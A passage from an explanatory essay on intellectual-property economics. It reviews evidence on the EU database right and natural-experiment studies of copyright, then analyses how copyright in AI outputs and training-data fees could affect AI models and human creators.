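The companies that hold the right have always liked it. In August and September 2005 the Commission ran an online survey of the database industry. Publishers argued that the right was crucial to their continued success, and most respondents said it had made the law clearer and protection cheaper. The Commission then asked for comments on whether to repeal the Directive, withdraw the right, amend it or change nothing. Cardinale reports that submissions favored keeping the right, amended or not, by 52 to 11.

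These answers are weak evidence about incentives, because a company that already owns a right will normally want to keep it, even if it would have made the same databases without it. The 2018 evaluation included more direct evidence. In a public consultation, 50.8% of database owners agreed that the right encouraged investment in advanced information processing or stimulated the production of databases. In the contractor's survey, however, most owners replied that the Directive had not influenced their own decisions on whether to invest in collecting data, setting up the database or checking its contents.

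The second result deserves more weight, because owners had good reason to say that the right mattered to them and most of them didn't say so. But both samples were small and self-selected. The consultation received 113 replies, including those from users and academics. The survey received 171, of which 66 came from experts and the rest from makers and users of databases.

In the consultation, 52.5% of the owners said they always used contract terms to control copying, including 78.6% of the publishers. In the survey, 24 respondents relied heavily or moderately on technical barriers such as passwords and encryption, 18 on contracts and 17 on database rights. The three overlap, because EU law on breaking technical barriers depends partly on the database right. A seller of unowned AI outputs would also use contracts and technical barriers in place of ownership. The Commission concluded that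 contracts and the other available protections might already give companies enough reason to make databases.

### Strangers who signed nothing

A property right gives database owners protection that a contract cannot, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose a legal publisher sells a law firm access to its archive on condition that the firm does not republish it. A clerk posts the archive online anyway, and a stranger copies it and opens a competing service. The publisher can sue the firm for breach of contract, but not the stranger, who never agreed to the terms. A property right applies to everyone, including the stranger and any company that uses software to collect pages from the publisher's own website. In the contractor's survey, 32% of database makers reported high or moderate benefits from this protection against third parties.

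American companies had made the same argument. Robert Aber, the general counsel of NASDAQ, testified for the 1998 bill on behalf of the information industry's trade association. He told Congress that contract law couldn't reach people who pirated databases from the internet, and that courts had recently limited the rule against misappropriating information to time-sensitive facts taken by a direct competitor. Congress didn't act, and American companies went on relying on contracts and technical barriers. Their lead over Europe in the directory didn't shrink. They didn't need a property right to stay ahead, though they might have produced even more with one.

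The Commission's answer to the owners is that they use the right after a dispute has arisen, mainly in litigation, and that this is different from being encouraged to invest. But a publisher who expects to be able to stop copyists also expects to earn more, and that expectation is an incentive to invest. The incentive increases investment only when it changes the publisher's decision, and in the mushroom guide example exclusivity did that only for a middle range of costs. The survey suggests that few European databases fall in that range, or that the right adds little to the revenue of those that do. Enforcing the right also costs money. Owners at a workshop for the 2018 evaluation complained about the expense of proving that someone had copied their data once the copyist had reformatted it or merged it with other data.

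The database right can leave an owner with less control over its customers than it would have without the right. The Directive guarantees lawful users of a protected database certain freedoms that no contract can remove. In 2015, in a dispute between the airline Ryanair and a price-comparison website, the Court of Justice decided that these guarantees do not extend to a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. The maker of an unprotected database may therefore use a contract to forbid customers from taking even small extracts, if national contract law allows it, which the maker of a protected database may not do.

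### What the right cost other people

Early critics expected serious harm. Onsrud, a professor at the University of Maine, warned American officials in 2001 that scientists who took measurements from published tables and set them beside their own results might be breaking the new European law. Maurer's interviews and the early court cases suggested to him that dominant companies would harass competitors with threats to sue.

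The 2018 evaluation found less harm, although 63.5% of the users who gave an opinion in the consultation thought the Directive's costs outweighed its benefits and only 19.2% thought the reverse. When asked about obstacles, users mostly named prices and contract terms, which would exist without the right. The Commission found no significant case in which the right had blocked access to data, and it attributed this partly to the 2004 rulings.

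The right probably also did less harm because people ignored it. Libraries had spent years linking their catalogs, each of which might be a protected database. Europe had coped with the Directive "by almost totally ignoring it", according to the European library association EBLIDA's reply to the 2005 evaluation, *Response to Commission evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2006). But a right that people mostly ignore can hardly encourage much investment.

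Some of the clearest harm came from governments' use of the right. Public bodies used it to block the re-use of census data, official maps and traffic data, and French local authorities used it to keep genealogical records from a website until France's highest administrative court ruled against them in 2017. Taxpayers had already paid for this material, and the authorities would have collected it anyway, so the right restricted access without encouraging the production of more data. A 2019 EU law on open data solved most of the problem by barring public bodies from using the right to prevent re-use of documents the law covers.

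The legal scholar Mark Davison, quoted in a later version of Onsrud's talk, concluded that the Directive "was a mistake", and that it was almost impossible to undo because rights are hard to take away once people have them. The Commission's conduct supports his second point. In 2005 it listed repeal as an option but predicted considerable resistance from the industry, and after the 52 to 11 response it left the right alone. In 2018 it again found that nobody had shown an effect on production, and decided that even limited reform would be disproportionate. The Commission required evidence to change the right but not to keep it, and anyone designing a new right for AI outputs should expect the same.

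### Narrower since 2021

Courts and lawmakers have since cut the right back without repealing it. In *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons*, decided in June 2021, a company that ran a website of job advertisements sued a specialized search engine that had copied and indexed them. The search engine's users could search the advertisements there and follow links to the original site. In 2013 the Court of Justice had ruled against a fairly similar service that searched other sites for used cars, reasoning that it came close to being a parasitic competitor.

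This time the Court added the condition that copying and indexing a substantial part of a database infringes the right only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering the investment through the normal operation of the database. The Court also told national judges to weigh the maker's interest against the interest of users and competitors in accessing information and building new products from it. It sent the case back to the Latvian court to apply the test.

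The condition brings the law closer to the economists' ideal of just enough exclusivity to recover the cost. A search engine that sends job seekers to the original site may even help the site earn its money back. But the condition also creates uncertainty, because a company that wants to index a database now has to guess how a judge will assess the database maker's revenue.

Lawmakers then excluded some machine data from the database right. According to the European Commission's *EU copyright law*, the Commission had announced a review of the Directive in its 2021 work program, with a focus on sharing and trading data from machines. The main result was Article 43 of the Data Act, a 2023 regulation that has applied since September 2025. The Act lets the owner of a connected product, such as a car or tractor that records data about its own use, get that data and have it passed to a repair shop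 or another company. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data that such a product generates or that someone obtains from it, so a tractor manufacturer cannot refuse a farmer's request on the ground that it owns the database.

In 2017 the Commission had suggested a new right for producers of machine-generated data, to make such data easier to trade. Six years later the EU instead gave people access to the data, and it removed the doubt about sensor data that the German toll case had raised.

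The Commission's larger 2025 proposal to simplify EU digital law leaves out the Database Directive. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text for a meeting of national delegations on June 15, 2026, lists the Data Act and several other laws for amendment or repeal, but not the Directive. The Commission is also considering a wider change to copyright law. It opened a call for evidence on May 13, 2026, and a proposal could follow in 2027, according to OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026).

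## What do studies of stronger and weaker copyright show?

The European database right took effect across most of the continent at about the same time, so economists had little to compare it with. Copyright is also hard to study, and Biasi and Moser (2018) give two reasons in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*. Copyright lasts so long that the few works still on sale when it ends are unusually durable, which makes them a poor guide to the rest. Legislators also tend to change the law after lobbying, as they did in the 1998 American extension, so the reasons for the change are connected with the works themselves.

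To estimate the effect of copyright, researchers look for natural experiments, in which some accident changes the protection of one group of works but not of a similar group. They subtract the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same years. If yearly citations to the affected books rise by five and citations to comparable books rise by two, researchers attribute the remaining three to the change in protection. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had protection stayed the same.

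### Starting from nothing

The best evidence that copyright leads people to create new work comes from Italian opera. Which Italian states adopted copyright depended on when Napoleon's armies won control of them. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, compared changes in opera production between states with and without copyright. Adopting copyright led to significantly more new operas, and the operas were also better, judged by their immediate success and longevity.

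Both results fit the standard theory. Without copyright, a theater in the next town could stage an opera without paying the composer. Once he could charge for later performances, an opera that theaters revived for decades earned him far more than one that closed in a week, which gave him a reason to put more effort into his work.

Extending copyright beyond the composer's life brought no benefit, which is unsurprising because such distant payments add little to a copyright's present value. At 5% interest, $1 a year for the next 40 years is worth about $17 today. Another 70 years of payments to the composer's heirs, as under current American law, would raise that to just under $20, and only if theaters were still paying for the opera a century later.

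The main weakness is that some of the difference between states could come from operas moving between them. If a composer took an opera to a state where he could own it, the count rose there and fell in the state he left, but Italy had no more operas than before. Governments that adopted copyright may also have changed other things that mattered to theaters. And the evidence comes from one art form two centuries ago, in a business where composers could hardly keep scores secret because singers and players needed copies.

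The United States moved in roughly the opposite direction in 1991, when *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service*, a case about phone books, ended copyright for effort alone. When the European Commission drafted the Database Directive, it expected this change to weaken the incentive to produce databases. According to the book chapter *Footprints of Feist in European Database Directive*, investment in American electronic databases continued, and it is doubtful how much copyright for effort had encouraged them.

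Continued investment is weak evidence here, because computers and networks were getting cheaper throughout the 1990s, and investment might have grown faster with protection. The ruling also applied to the whole country at once. A researcher could in principle compare regions where federal appeals courts had already required creativity before 1991 with the rest, but publishers sold nationwide, which would blur the comparison. In *A New Outlook on the Economic Dimension of the Database Protection Debate*, the legal scholar Miriam Bitton reviews conflicting studies of whether database makers need legal protection and considers them inconclusive.

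The phone book in the case would have existed whether or not anyone could copy it, like the horse-racing lists in the British case. Kansas required telephone companies to publish a directory every year, and Rural earned money from the advertisements in its yellow pages.

### What readers pay

The effect of a stronger right is easier to see once a work exists, starting with the price. Before 1814, British copyright lasted 14 years, plus another 14 if the author was still alive when the first term ended. The Copyright Act of 1814 changed this to 28 years or the author's lifetime, whichever was longer. It therefore doubled protection for books whose authors had died within the first 14 years and added less for books by living authors, a difference Parliament had not intended.

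Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018), in *Dead poets' property*, used this accident to measure how a longer term affects prices, and found that doubling the term was associated with a price rise of roughly 50%. The extra years helped publishers charge different readers different prices over time. A publisher could first sell an expensive edition to people who wanted the book at once, then release a cheap edition after they had all bought it. This fails when copyright is about to run out, because readers know that cheap copies are coming and can wait.

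The study measures prices, not how many readers went without books. Books by dead authors may also have differed from books by living ones in ways that affected their price after 1814. The study is one-sided as evidence about incentives, since dead authors cannot write more. Living authors may have gained something, because Biasi and Moser cite earlier work by MacGarvie and Moser which found that publishers paid authors more when copyright became stronger.

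Biasi and Moser studied a sudden weakening of copyright. In 1942 President Roosevelt authorized an official, the Alien Property Custodian, to take control of enemy-owned property, including copyrights. American publishers could then bid for licenses to reprint German books unchanged, in German, which most scientists could still read. Publishers could not extend these six-month licenses, so one that charged too much risked losing the market to another. The program offered 334 books, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics. Their average price fell by 25%. One handbook of laboratory methods fell from $128 to $84.50 a set.

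To find out whether scientists made more use of the cheaper books, Biasi and Moser compared citations by authors writing in English with citations to the same books by authors writing in other languages, who did not benefit directly. They then made the same comparison for Swiss-owned books, which the program could not touch because Switzerland was neutral. Relative to these comparisons, English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by 67%. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) gives the same result as 0.202 extra citations per book per year, or about one more every five years. The percentage is large partly because a typical book received few citations a year.

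This is apparently because poorer institutions could now afford the books. By 1956 the reprints had reached both rich and poor libraries, while the Swiss books remained mostly at Yale and Chicago. Citations rose most within 25 miles of a library that held a reprint. After the program, universities within that distance also produced 2.2 times more mathematics doctorates a year than those further away, and patents that drew on the reprinted books rose by 15%. The gains were much larger in mathematics than in chemistry, probably because chemists need laboratories as well as books.

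American science grew greatly after the war, and refugee scientists brought German learning with them, so citations to the reprinted books might have risen anyway. The Swiss comparison accounts for the general growth, and removing the refugees from the data changed the estimates little. Citations are also an imperfect measure of what scientists learn from a book. In a randomized trial that Biasi and Moser discuss, scientists downloaded freely available journal articles more than other articles but did not cite them more within a year. A year may be too short to see an effect, since borrowing of the wartime reprints began around 1946 and peaked around 1955.

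The German authors had already written their books and could not have foreseen the seizure, so the program did not measurably reduce incentives. A permanent rule allowing such reprints would be different, because authors and publishers would expect it. The reprinters still paid royalties, which the American government collected for the benefit of the original owners. Ending exclusivity was enough to lower prices even with these payments.

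### Text and photographs

In December 2008 Google Books, with the publisher's consent, put every issue of the American magazine *Baseball Digest* online for anyone to read free of charge, so price was not a barrier. The issues from before 1964 were out of copyright, because American law at the time required owners to renew copyright after 28 years and the publisher never did. Renewal was automatic for later issues, so they were still in copyright. Anyone could therefore read every issue but freely copy only the older ones.

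Nagaraj (2017), in *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, counted how often, between 2004 and 2012, Wikipedia cited each year's issues of a magazine. Editors hardly cited it before it went online. Afterwards, citations to old and new issues both rose, but out-of-copyright issues gained about 5.6 more citations per publication year than those still in copyright. Nagaraj reports this as a 135% increase over the average of 4.2. That percentage overstates the effect because the average includes the years before 2009, when there were almost no citations. His more cautious estimate is about 32%.

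Almost the whole difference came from pictures. The table shows the average number of citations in 2012 to one year's issues.

| Issues | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1944–1963, out of copyright | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 1964–1984, in copyright | 0.1 | 10.2 |

Copyright had almost no effect on reuse where people could work around it. An editor who reads in a copyrighted article that a pitcher won 20 games can write that in her own words, because copyright does not cover facts. Copyright nearly stopped the reuse of material that people could not work around, such as photographs, which cannot be reworded.

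Pages about players who started before 1964 also gained about 20% more visitors than pages about later players, which suggests that readers noticed the difference. Nagaraj warns that he had little traffic data from before 2008, so this figure is much less reliable than the citation counts. The gains seem to have gone mainly to pages about players who were good enough to be in an encyclopedia but not famous, and for whom other material was scarce.

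The result depended on a few very active editors, as most of the rise came around 2011, after they realized that the old issues were free to copy. One told Nagaraj that he found out when he noticed a free picture of the player Brooks Robinson. Wikipedia's volunteers also have no budget for photographs, whereas a newspaper might have bought a license. The magazine's owner was easy to identify and had already agreed to let people read every page for free, yet the photographs from later issues went almost unused.

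### Selling access by contract

The race to read the human genome, the complete set of human genes, provides the closest historical test of how contracts affect reuse when the seller has no copyright.

The public Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, published its results for anyone to use. Celera, a private company founded in 1998, set out to do the same work faster and sell access. In 2001 it published an incomplete draft and stopped. Academic researchers could use the data free for non-commercial work, but nobody could redistribute them. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and any company that wanted to base a product on the data had to negotiate a license. These terms mattered only for the 1,682 genes, out of about 28,000, that the public project had not yet sequenced. Everyone knew that the project would sequence those by 2003 and that Celera's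 control over them would then end.

*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams 2012) tracked these genes. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the other genes that became available in the same year. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Celera's terms don't account for the whole gap, because the public project had first targeted genes with known medical importance, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average.

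Williams dealt with this in two further ways. She compared the same gene before and after it became free, and she compared the 1,047 genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that did so in 2003. Scientific interest before 2001 did not predict which year a gene fell into, so the second comparison is close to a randomized one. She estimated that the restriction reduced research and products by 20 to 30%. The genes that became free in 2003 soon attracted as many papers a year as the 2002 genes, but in 2008 scientists still knew less about what those genes do. The extra year of restriction seems to have delayed progress by about a year, and researchers did not make up the lost time.

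In theory, Celera and a company with an idea for a test should have reached a deal, since both would have gained from it. Williams thinks they often failed to agree because each side knew things the other did not. For example, Celera could not tell how much a test would cost to develop, so it did not know how high a fee the developer could pay. A developer that finished its research before asking for a license had already spent the money and was in a poor position to bargain.

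A right over existing work does not always slow the people who build on it. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful applications to patent human genes and found that, on average, the patents had no quantitatively important effect on later research and investment. The reason this result differs from Celera's is uncertain. One possibility is that Celera's terms governed the data themselves and scientists had to accept them before starting, while a patent is a public document that its owner may never enforce.

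Williams also did not try to measure whether the hope of selling data made the genome available sooner. After Celera started, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003. If Celera's entry made most of the genome available even a year sooner, the benefit could have outweighed the harm from its control of 6% of genes. Williams concludes only that, given that Celera had done the work, the public might have been better off paying it a lump sum and releasing the data at once.

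### From operas to AI outputs

Only the opera study found that protection led to more new work. The studies of reprints, baseball photographs and genes began with material that already existed, so they could detect the harm a right does but hardly its benefit. Nobody has measured both for the same works, and there is no way to subtract lost citations from extra operas. Works that nobody made are also much harder to count than works that nobody reused, so there will probably always be more evidence of the harm than of the benefit.

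Copyright did the most good where composers had previously had no protection and the first copy took a great deal of work to make. Lengthening copyright where it already existed raised prices and, in the opera case, did not increase output. Restrictions on existing material did the most harm when people had no other way to get what they needed.

Like the operas, most AI outputs have no protection to begin with. But a typical AI picture or product description can be made without paying anyone for months of work, so there is little reason to expect the increase that the Italian states saw. The opera result is a better guide to expensive outputs, such as a long run by an AI agent or the expert-checked mushroom guide.

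The improvement in the operas' quality may matter more than the increase in their number, because AI generators already supply plenty of pictures and songs but perhaps too few good ones. Composers took more care when they could earn money from lasting success, and the same could be true of people who pick through hundreds of AI songs and rework the best. This is probably the strongest argument the opera study offers for protecting AI outputs. But American law already protects the creative changes these people make, so a new right would mainly add an incentive to pick and check outputs.

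The evidence on reuse needs adjusting too, because people may be able to generate a substitute for an AI output they can't freely reuse. Suppose a teacher wants 300 pictures for a course on birds' nests and finds suitable AI-made ones online, each with a different owner. If it takes her 20 minutes to find and write to each owner, getting permission will take 100 hours. Generating 300 new pictures might take an afternoon, so she will do that instead, and the owners' rights will have taken up only an afternoon of her time. For her purposes AI pictures are like the text in *Baseball Digest*, which editors could rewrite. The magazine's photographs are harder to replace, because a model that can draw a 1950s baseball player still can't take a new photograph of Brooks Robinson from that time.

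Some AI outputs are harder to replace. Hundreds of programs may depend on one software library, and all of them would need retesting if it were replaced. Researchers who want to compare their results need to use the same dataset. A second mushroom guide would be cheap to generate, but no expert would have checked it. If a company owned outputs like these and charged for them, the people who build on them could be in the same position as the developers who needed a license from Celera.

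So the benefit and the cost of a right would both fall mainly on outputs that are expensive to make again. For a picture that anyone can replace in a minute, both would be close to zero. For a software library that took $30,000 of computing, the right might be the reason the library exists, but it might also keep thousands of programmers from using it. The studies do not show which effect would be larger. The opera result suggests that a right lasting a few years would provide much of any incentive, and the British book prices suggest that a longer right would mean higher prices for readers.

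The number of AI outputs creates a problem that none of these studies could have measured. If copyright covered every output automatically, as it covers every photograph a person takes, most owners would have forgotten making the output. A careful publisher would have to avoid all of this material or risk infringement. The in-copyright photographs in *Baseball Digest* went unused even though the magazine had a single owner who was easy to find.

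Accidental resemblance is another difficulty. Copyright forbids only copying, so two people who independently write the same sentence do not infringe each other's rights. But courts often infer copying when two works are very similar and the second author could have seen the first. That inference is reasonable for operas, because two composers would not write the same one by chance. But a model may give two customers nearly the same product description. If copyright covered both, the second customer could face a claim from the first, whose text she had never read, and would need records of her own prompt to defend herself.

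If outputs stay unowned, a contract like Celera's holds people back only until someone else can produce the same thing. In Celera's case, that took a large public consortium up to two years, and the public paid for work that a company had already done. For a cheap AI output, it takes minutes. To reproduce the $30,000 library, a rival has to spend about $30,000, unless models have become cheaper.

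## How would copyright in AI outputs affect AI models and human creators?

Copyright in AI outputs could change AI models, because developers train them on what people write, draw and record. If copyright made AI outputs more profitable, more people would use AI instead of working by hand, and developers would have less new human work to train on. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024, revised December 2025) presents an economic model of this feedback loop. The model considers how much protection AI outputs get together with how much developers pay for training data. Its numbers are not based on measurements, so it is a better guide to how the effects arise than to how large they are.

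### Who works by hand and who uses AI

Each creator can make one work in a period. A good work is worth 1 to consumers and a bad one is worth nothing. A creator's skill, x, runs from 0 to 1 and is the chance that a work she makes by hand turns out good. Copyright lets her capture a share β of a good work's value, and the work costs her c_H to make. On average she earns

βx − c_H

If she uses AI, she earns on average

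φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − c_A − p

The part in square brackets is her chance of making a good work with AI. It is a weighted average of the AI model's quality, X, and her own skill. The weight on X is λ, the degree of automation, and if λ were 1 her skill would make no difference. She pays p for the AI service and spends c_A in time and effort, which is less than c_H.

AI-copyrightability (φ) is the income from a good AI work as a fraction of the income from an equally good human work. If the law treats the two alike, φ is 1. It never falls to zero, because people can earn something even from a work that nobody owns.

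An extra 0.1 of skill adds 0.1β to what a creator earns by hand, but only a fraction (1 − λ)φ of that with AI. The most skilled creators therefore work by hand, while those in the middle do better with AI because it costs less. The least skilled may produce nothing, because even with AI their work would not earn back its cost.

For most of their figures, Yang and Zhang set c_H at 0.3, c_A at 0.05, and λ and β at 0.6. Suppose that the AI model's quality is 0.4 and the service is free, as it is in the first period, when competition pushes its price down to the running cost of zero. A creator with skill x then earns 0.6x − 0.3 by hand, which is positive above a skill of 0.5. If φ is 0.25, using AI earns 0.06x − 0.014, which is positive above a skill of 0.23, but working by hand earns more above 0.53. If φ is 0.5, using AI earns 0.12x + 0.022, which is positive at every level of skill, so nobody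 is idle.

The table gives the results for creators spread evenly over the range of skill.

| φ | Skill at which hand-made work begins | Good human works per creator | Good AI works per creator | All good works per creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.360 | 0.116 | 0.476 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.526 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.137 | 0.350 | 0.487 |
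| 1 | Nowhere | 0 | 0.440 | 0.440 |

Protection increases the number of good works until φ reaches about 0.35, when everyone is making something. Beyond that, more protection only moves skilled people from working by hand to using AI, which makes their works cheaper but less often good. Hand-made work disappears once φ passes about 0.91.

The most skilled creator always makes a good work by hand, but does so only 64% of the time with AI. At a φ of 1 she still uses AI, because it saves her 0.25 in costs and reduces her income by only 0.216. But her lower success rate destroys 0.36 of value, which is more than she saves, and consumers bear the part of the loss that she doesn't.

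A better AI model reduces this harm, though it also makes hand-made work disappear sooner. With a perfect AI model, hand-made work would disappear at a φ of about 0.58, but every creator would then have at least as good a chance of success using AI as working by hand.

### Plenty of old data

In the second period, the AI company trains a better AI model and creators choose again. The company may have to pay a fee for each human work it trains on. American lawyers disagree about whether this training is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission or payment.

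If there is a large stock of human work that nobody has yet used for training, free training is the best rule because it produces the best AI model, the highest income for creators in the second period, and the highest net benefit to society. Protection for outputs cannot affect the AI model in this case, since the company already has all the data it wants. If the company pays a fee, stronger protection helps because it makes the AI service more valuable to creators, which helps pay for training.

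Creators always gain from stronger protection of outputs. Consumers may lose, because they pay more for good AI works and get fewer good human ones. When the existing AI model is already good, free training with full copyright in outputs is best for both creators and society. In London Business School's *To copyright or not to copyright*, Yang cites video as a field where old data is still abundant.

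### When old data runs out

Yang thinks text has already reached the opposite state, because AI models have been trained on so much of the existing stock. Yu and Xiong (2026) likewise assume in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* that the available human text is about a tenth of what the next generation of the largest AI models will need.

If no old data remains, the company can train only on the good works that people made by hand in the first period, so each person who switches to AI reduces the training data. In the examples that Yang and Zhang calculate, each 0.14 good human works per creator halves the gap between the current AI model and a perfect one. The next table applies their equations to an AI model that starts at 0.4, with twice as many creators active in the second period as in the first.

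| φ | Next AI model's quality, free training | Next AI model's quality, fee of 0.2 per good human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

When training data is free, stronger copyright protection for AI outputs always makes the next AI model worse. The effect is small at first. Doubling the strength of protection, φ, from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the next model's quality only from 0.90 to 0.85, because the creators who switch to AI are less skilled and their handmade work was often bad. When φ is 1, nobody makes anything by hand, so the AI model does not improve.

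The fee reverses the pattern. It raises what a creator earns by hand from 0.6x − 0.3 to 0.8x − 0.3, so at a φ of 1 every creator with a skill above 0.70 goes back to working by hand. The company buys all their good works and recovers the money by charging creators about 0.025 each for the better AI model. At a φ of 0.25, AI works earn so little that creators would gain less from a better AI model than it would cost them, so the company buys no data and the fee stops progress. A very high fee also stops progress at any φ. Yang and Zhang find that a moderate fee is generally best once data is scarce.

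The best AI model when training is free is about as good as the best when developers must pay to train, so a country can reach that quality in two ways. It can leave outputs mostly unowned and let developers train for free, or it can protect outputs and make developers pay.

The United States is closer to the first combination. Its Copyright Office protects little of what users generate, and in 2025 a federal court in California held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, though its use of pirated copies was not. *Market Design for AI* recounts that another judge accepted Meta's use of pirated books but stressed that better evidence might have changed the result. If training stays mostly free, Yang and Zhang advise governments that want rapid AI progress to keep protection for outputs at its lowest level. Chinese courts already protect some AI-generated images, which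 gives China more reason to ensure that people are paid for new work.

These results depend on what a government wants. When data is scarce, a government that cares only about consumers should always choose the weakest protection for outputs. One that cares about AI progress or total welfare should choose considerably stronger protection, provided it can also set the fee.

### Can AI outputs replace human work in training?

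Yang and Zhang's finding that strong output rights do damage depends on their assumption that only good human work can improve an AI model. They justify this assumption with research on model collapse, the decline that follows when developers train each AI model on the outputs of the one before. They add that their conclusions still hold if AI outputs help a little, as long as human work helps more.

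The assumption is well supported when developers add nothing new. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, and reports that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. But developers who use synthetic data on purpose usually ask an AI model to rewrite human text, for example by turning an article into questions and answers.

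Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a standard part of training. They trained small AI models on mixtures of rewritten and original web text and found gains at every synthetic share from 10% to 90%. The gains were largest at 60% to 80% synthetic text, with an average test score of 16.8, against 13.8 for the best ordinary web text. Synthetic text alone did worse than a mixture for all four of their rewriting formats. With tutorials, for instance, the score fell from 14.3 to 12.3. The loss was mainly in everyday language and common sense.

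Yu and Xiong trained small AI models on only a tenth of the human text they would normally need. Repeating the same text soon stopped helping. Rewriting it to focus on what the model had not yet learned was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much text as repetition. At the two larger sizes, models trained this way outperformed models trained on the full amount of fresh human text.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes AI models that the developer PleIAs and its academic partners trained entirely on synthetic text generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Their 600-million-parameter model beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. It was weaker on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. Niklaus and colleagues tested the same dataset, named SYNTH, in a shorter training run, where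 it scored 10.0, the lowest of the four synthetic datasets they compared. So the success of fully synthetic training depends a good deal on how long the model is trained and which tests are used.

All three projects used human text as raw material, and all the AI models were small by current standards. They show that a given amount of human work can go much further than Yang and Zhang assume in their examples. If rewriting made each work count four times, the next AI model at a φ of 0.75 would reach 0.96 instead of 0.70. At a φ of 1 it would still reach only 0.40, because there would be no new human work to rewrite. Better use of data would therefore make most increases in protection nearly harmless to AI progress, but it wouldn't help if everyone had stopped working by hand.

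Even that conclusion is probably too pessimistic for fields where software can check the answer. For part of SYNTH, PleIAs took about 3,000 mathematical templates, changed the numbers and recalculated the solutions, so nobody had to write the new problems. There is no comparable check for whether a short story is good. AI companies also learn from users' reactions to outputs, a source of data that Yang and Zhang leave for later research.

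The supply of human work also depends on more than what copyright lets people earn. Contributors to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, are unpaid. *Market Design for AI* cites studies finding that the site's traffic fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared because people could get answers from AI. Denying copyright to AI outputs would not bring those contributors back.

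*Market Design for AI* also describes a problem that arises even while people keep producing works. As an AI model improves, people rely on it more and their works become more alike. Developers then train on these similar works and the AI model gets worse, an effect that Dai and his co-authors call the "curse of precision". Yang and Zhang's analysis cannot capture this because it treats every work as either human-made or AI-made, whereas many real works are both.

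### Telling human work from AI work

Copyright protection that depends on how a work was made is useful only if other people can find out how it was made. Yang and Zhang assume that they can, and point to labeling laws in China and California, penalties for fraud and better detection tools. They accept that identification may be imperfect in practice.

The example depends heavily on this assumption. A creator who passes off an AI work as her own earns as if φ were 1, regardless of the law. If everyone could do so safely, nobody would work by hand at the first period's prices, and a low φ would fail to preserve human training data as intended. Developers would also have trouble identifying the human works worth training on.

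### Companies with market power

The AI company in the model faces so much competition that it makes no profit and offers creators the best deal it can afford. Yang concedes in London Business School's article that where competition is weak, protecting outputs may mostly benefit dominant technology companies, while harming consumers and slowing progress in AI.

The example shows why. A creator with a skill of 0.5 earns nothing by hand, so she would pay up to her entire profit from using AI. That profit is 0.016 at a φ of 0.25 and 0.214 at a φ of 1. If φ rose from 0.25 to 1, a company without rivals could raise its price thirteenfold and take most of what the new right was supposed to give her. A high price would also protect the supply of training data, because some people would go back to working by hand. At a φ of 1 and a price of 0.1, those with a skill above 0.82 would do so.

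Market power causes more trouble when the company is buying. In Yang and Zhang's model, the regulator sets the fee, so the company can refuse to buy but cannot negotiate over the price. *Market Design for AI* considers creators who own their work and negotiate separately with a dominant AI company. The company pays them too little to bring about the best amount of human effort, even if bargaining is easy and every sale goes through. The shortfall is worst for the most original creators, because the company prefers typical material. Dai and his co-authors propose an intermediary that would bargain for creators as a group and pay each according to their contribution, although their calculations assume that the intermediary has all the information it needs.

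Paying creators for training data can also mean that they earn money from AI instead of from selling their own work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like the photo library Shutterstock, where customers can buy a creator's picture or generate one with an AI model trained on the creators' pictures. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to make sure the weaker creator still sells enough pictures to stay, because if she left she would take her data with her. If it shares its AI revenue with her, she will stay even with no sales, and the platform can raise the price of human pictures until her customers all turn to AI. The quality and price of the AI pictures are the same in both cases.

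Both creators and society as a whole gain, but consumers lose. Creators who care about having an audience may not see this outcome as a gain. It is a problem for anyone who wants a training fee to keep human work on the market, but less of one for Yang and Zhang, whose fee only needs to keep people producing something to train on. Luo and colleagues fix the quality of each creator's work in advance, so their model cannot show whether a creator with no customers would keep making new work.

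### Rights over training data alone

Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, considers only whether creators should be able to stop developers from training on their work, not who should own the outputs. He focuses on leakage, the chance that a user can get a creator's content from an AI model without paying for it. Yang and Zhang leave leakage out because they think AI outputs usually transform their sources instead of replacing them. In their model, creators stop working by hand because AI is cheaper, whereas in Gans's model, creators put less effort into their work because AI takes some of their customers.

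Large AI models learn from so many works that Gans assumes negotiation is impossible. Copyright therefore keeps the works out of training altogether. Under the functional forms he chooses, free training is better for society if

γ > ρ² / [2(1 − ρ)]

where ρ is the average leakage and γ measures how much human content lowers the cost of a good AI model. If half of all content leaks, γ has to exceed 0.25. That is a low bar, since at that level training on everyone's work makes an AI model of any given quality only about 3% cheaper. Free training wins so easily partly because leaked content still reaches people who would never have bought the original.

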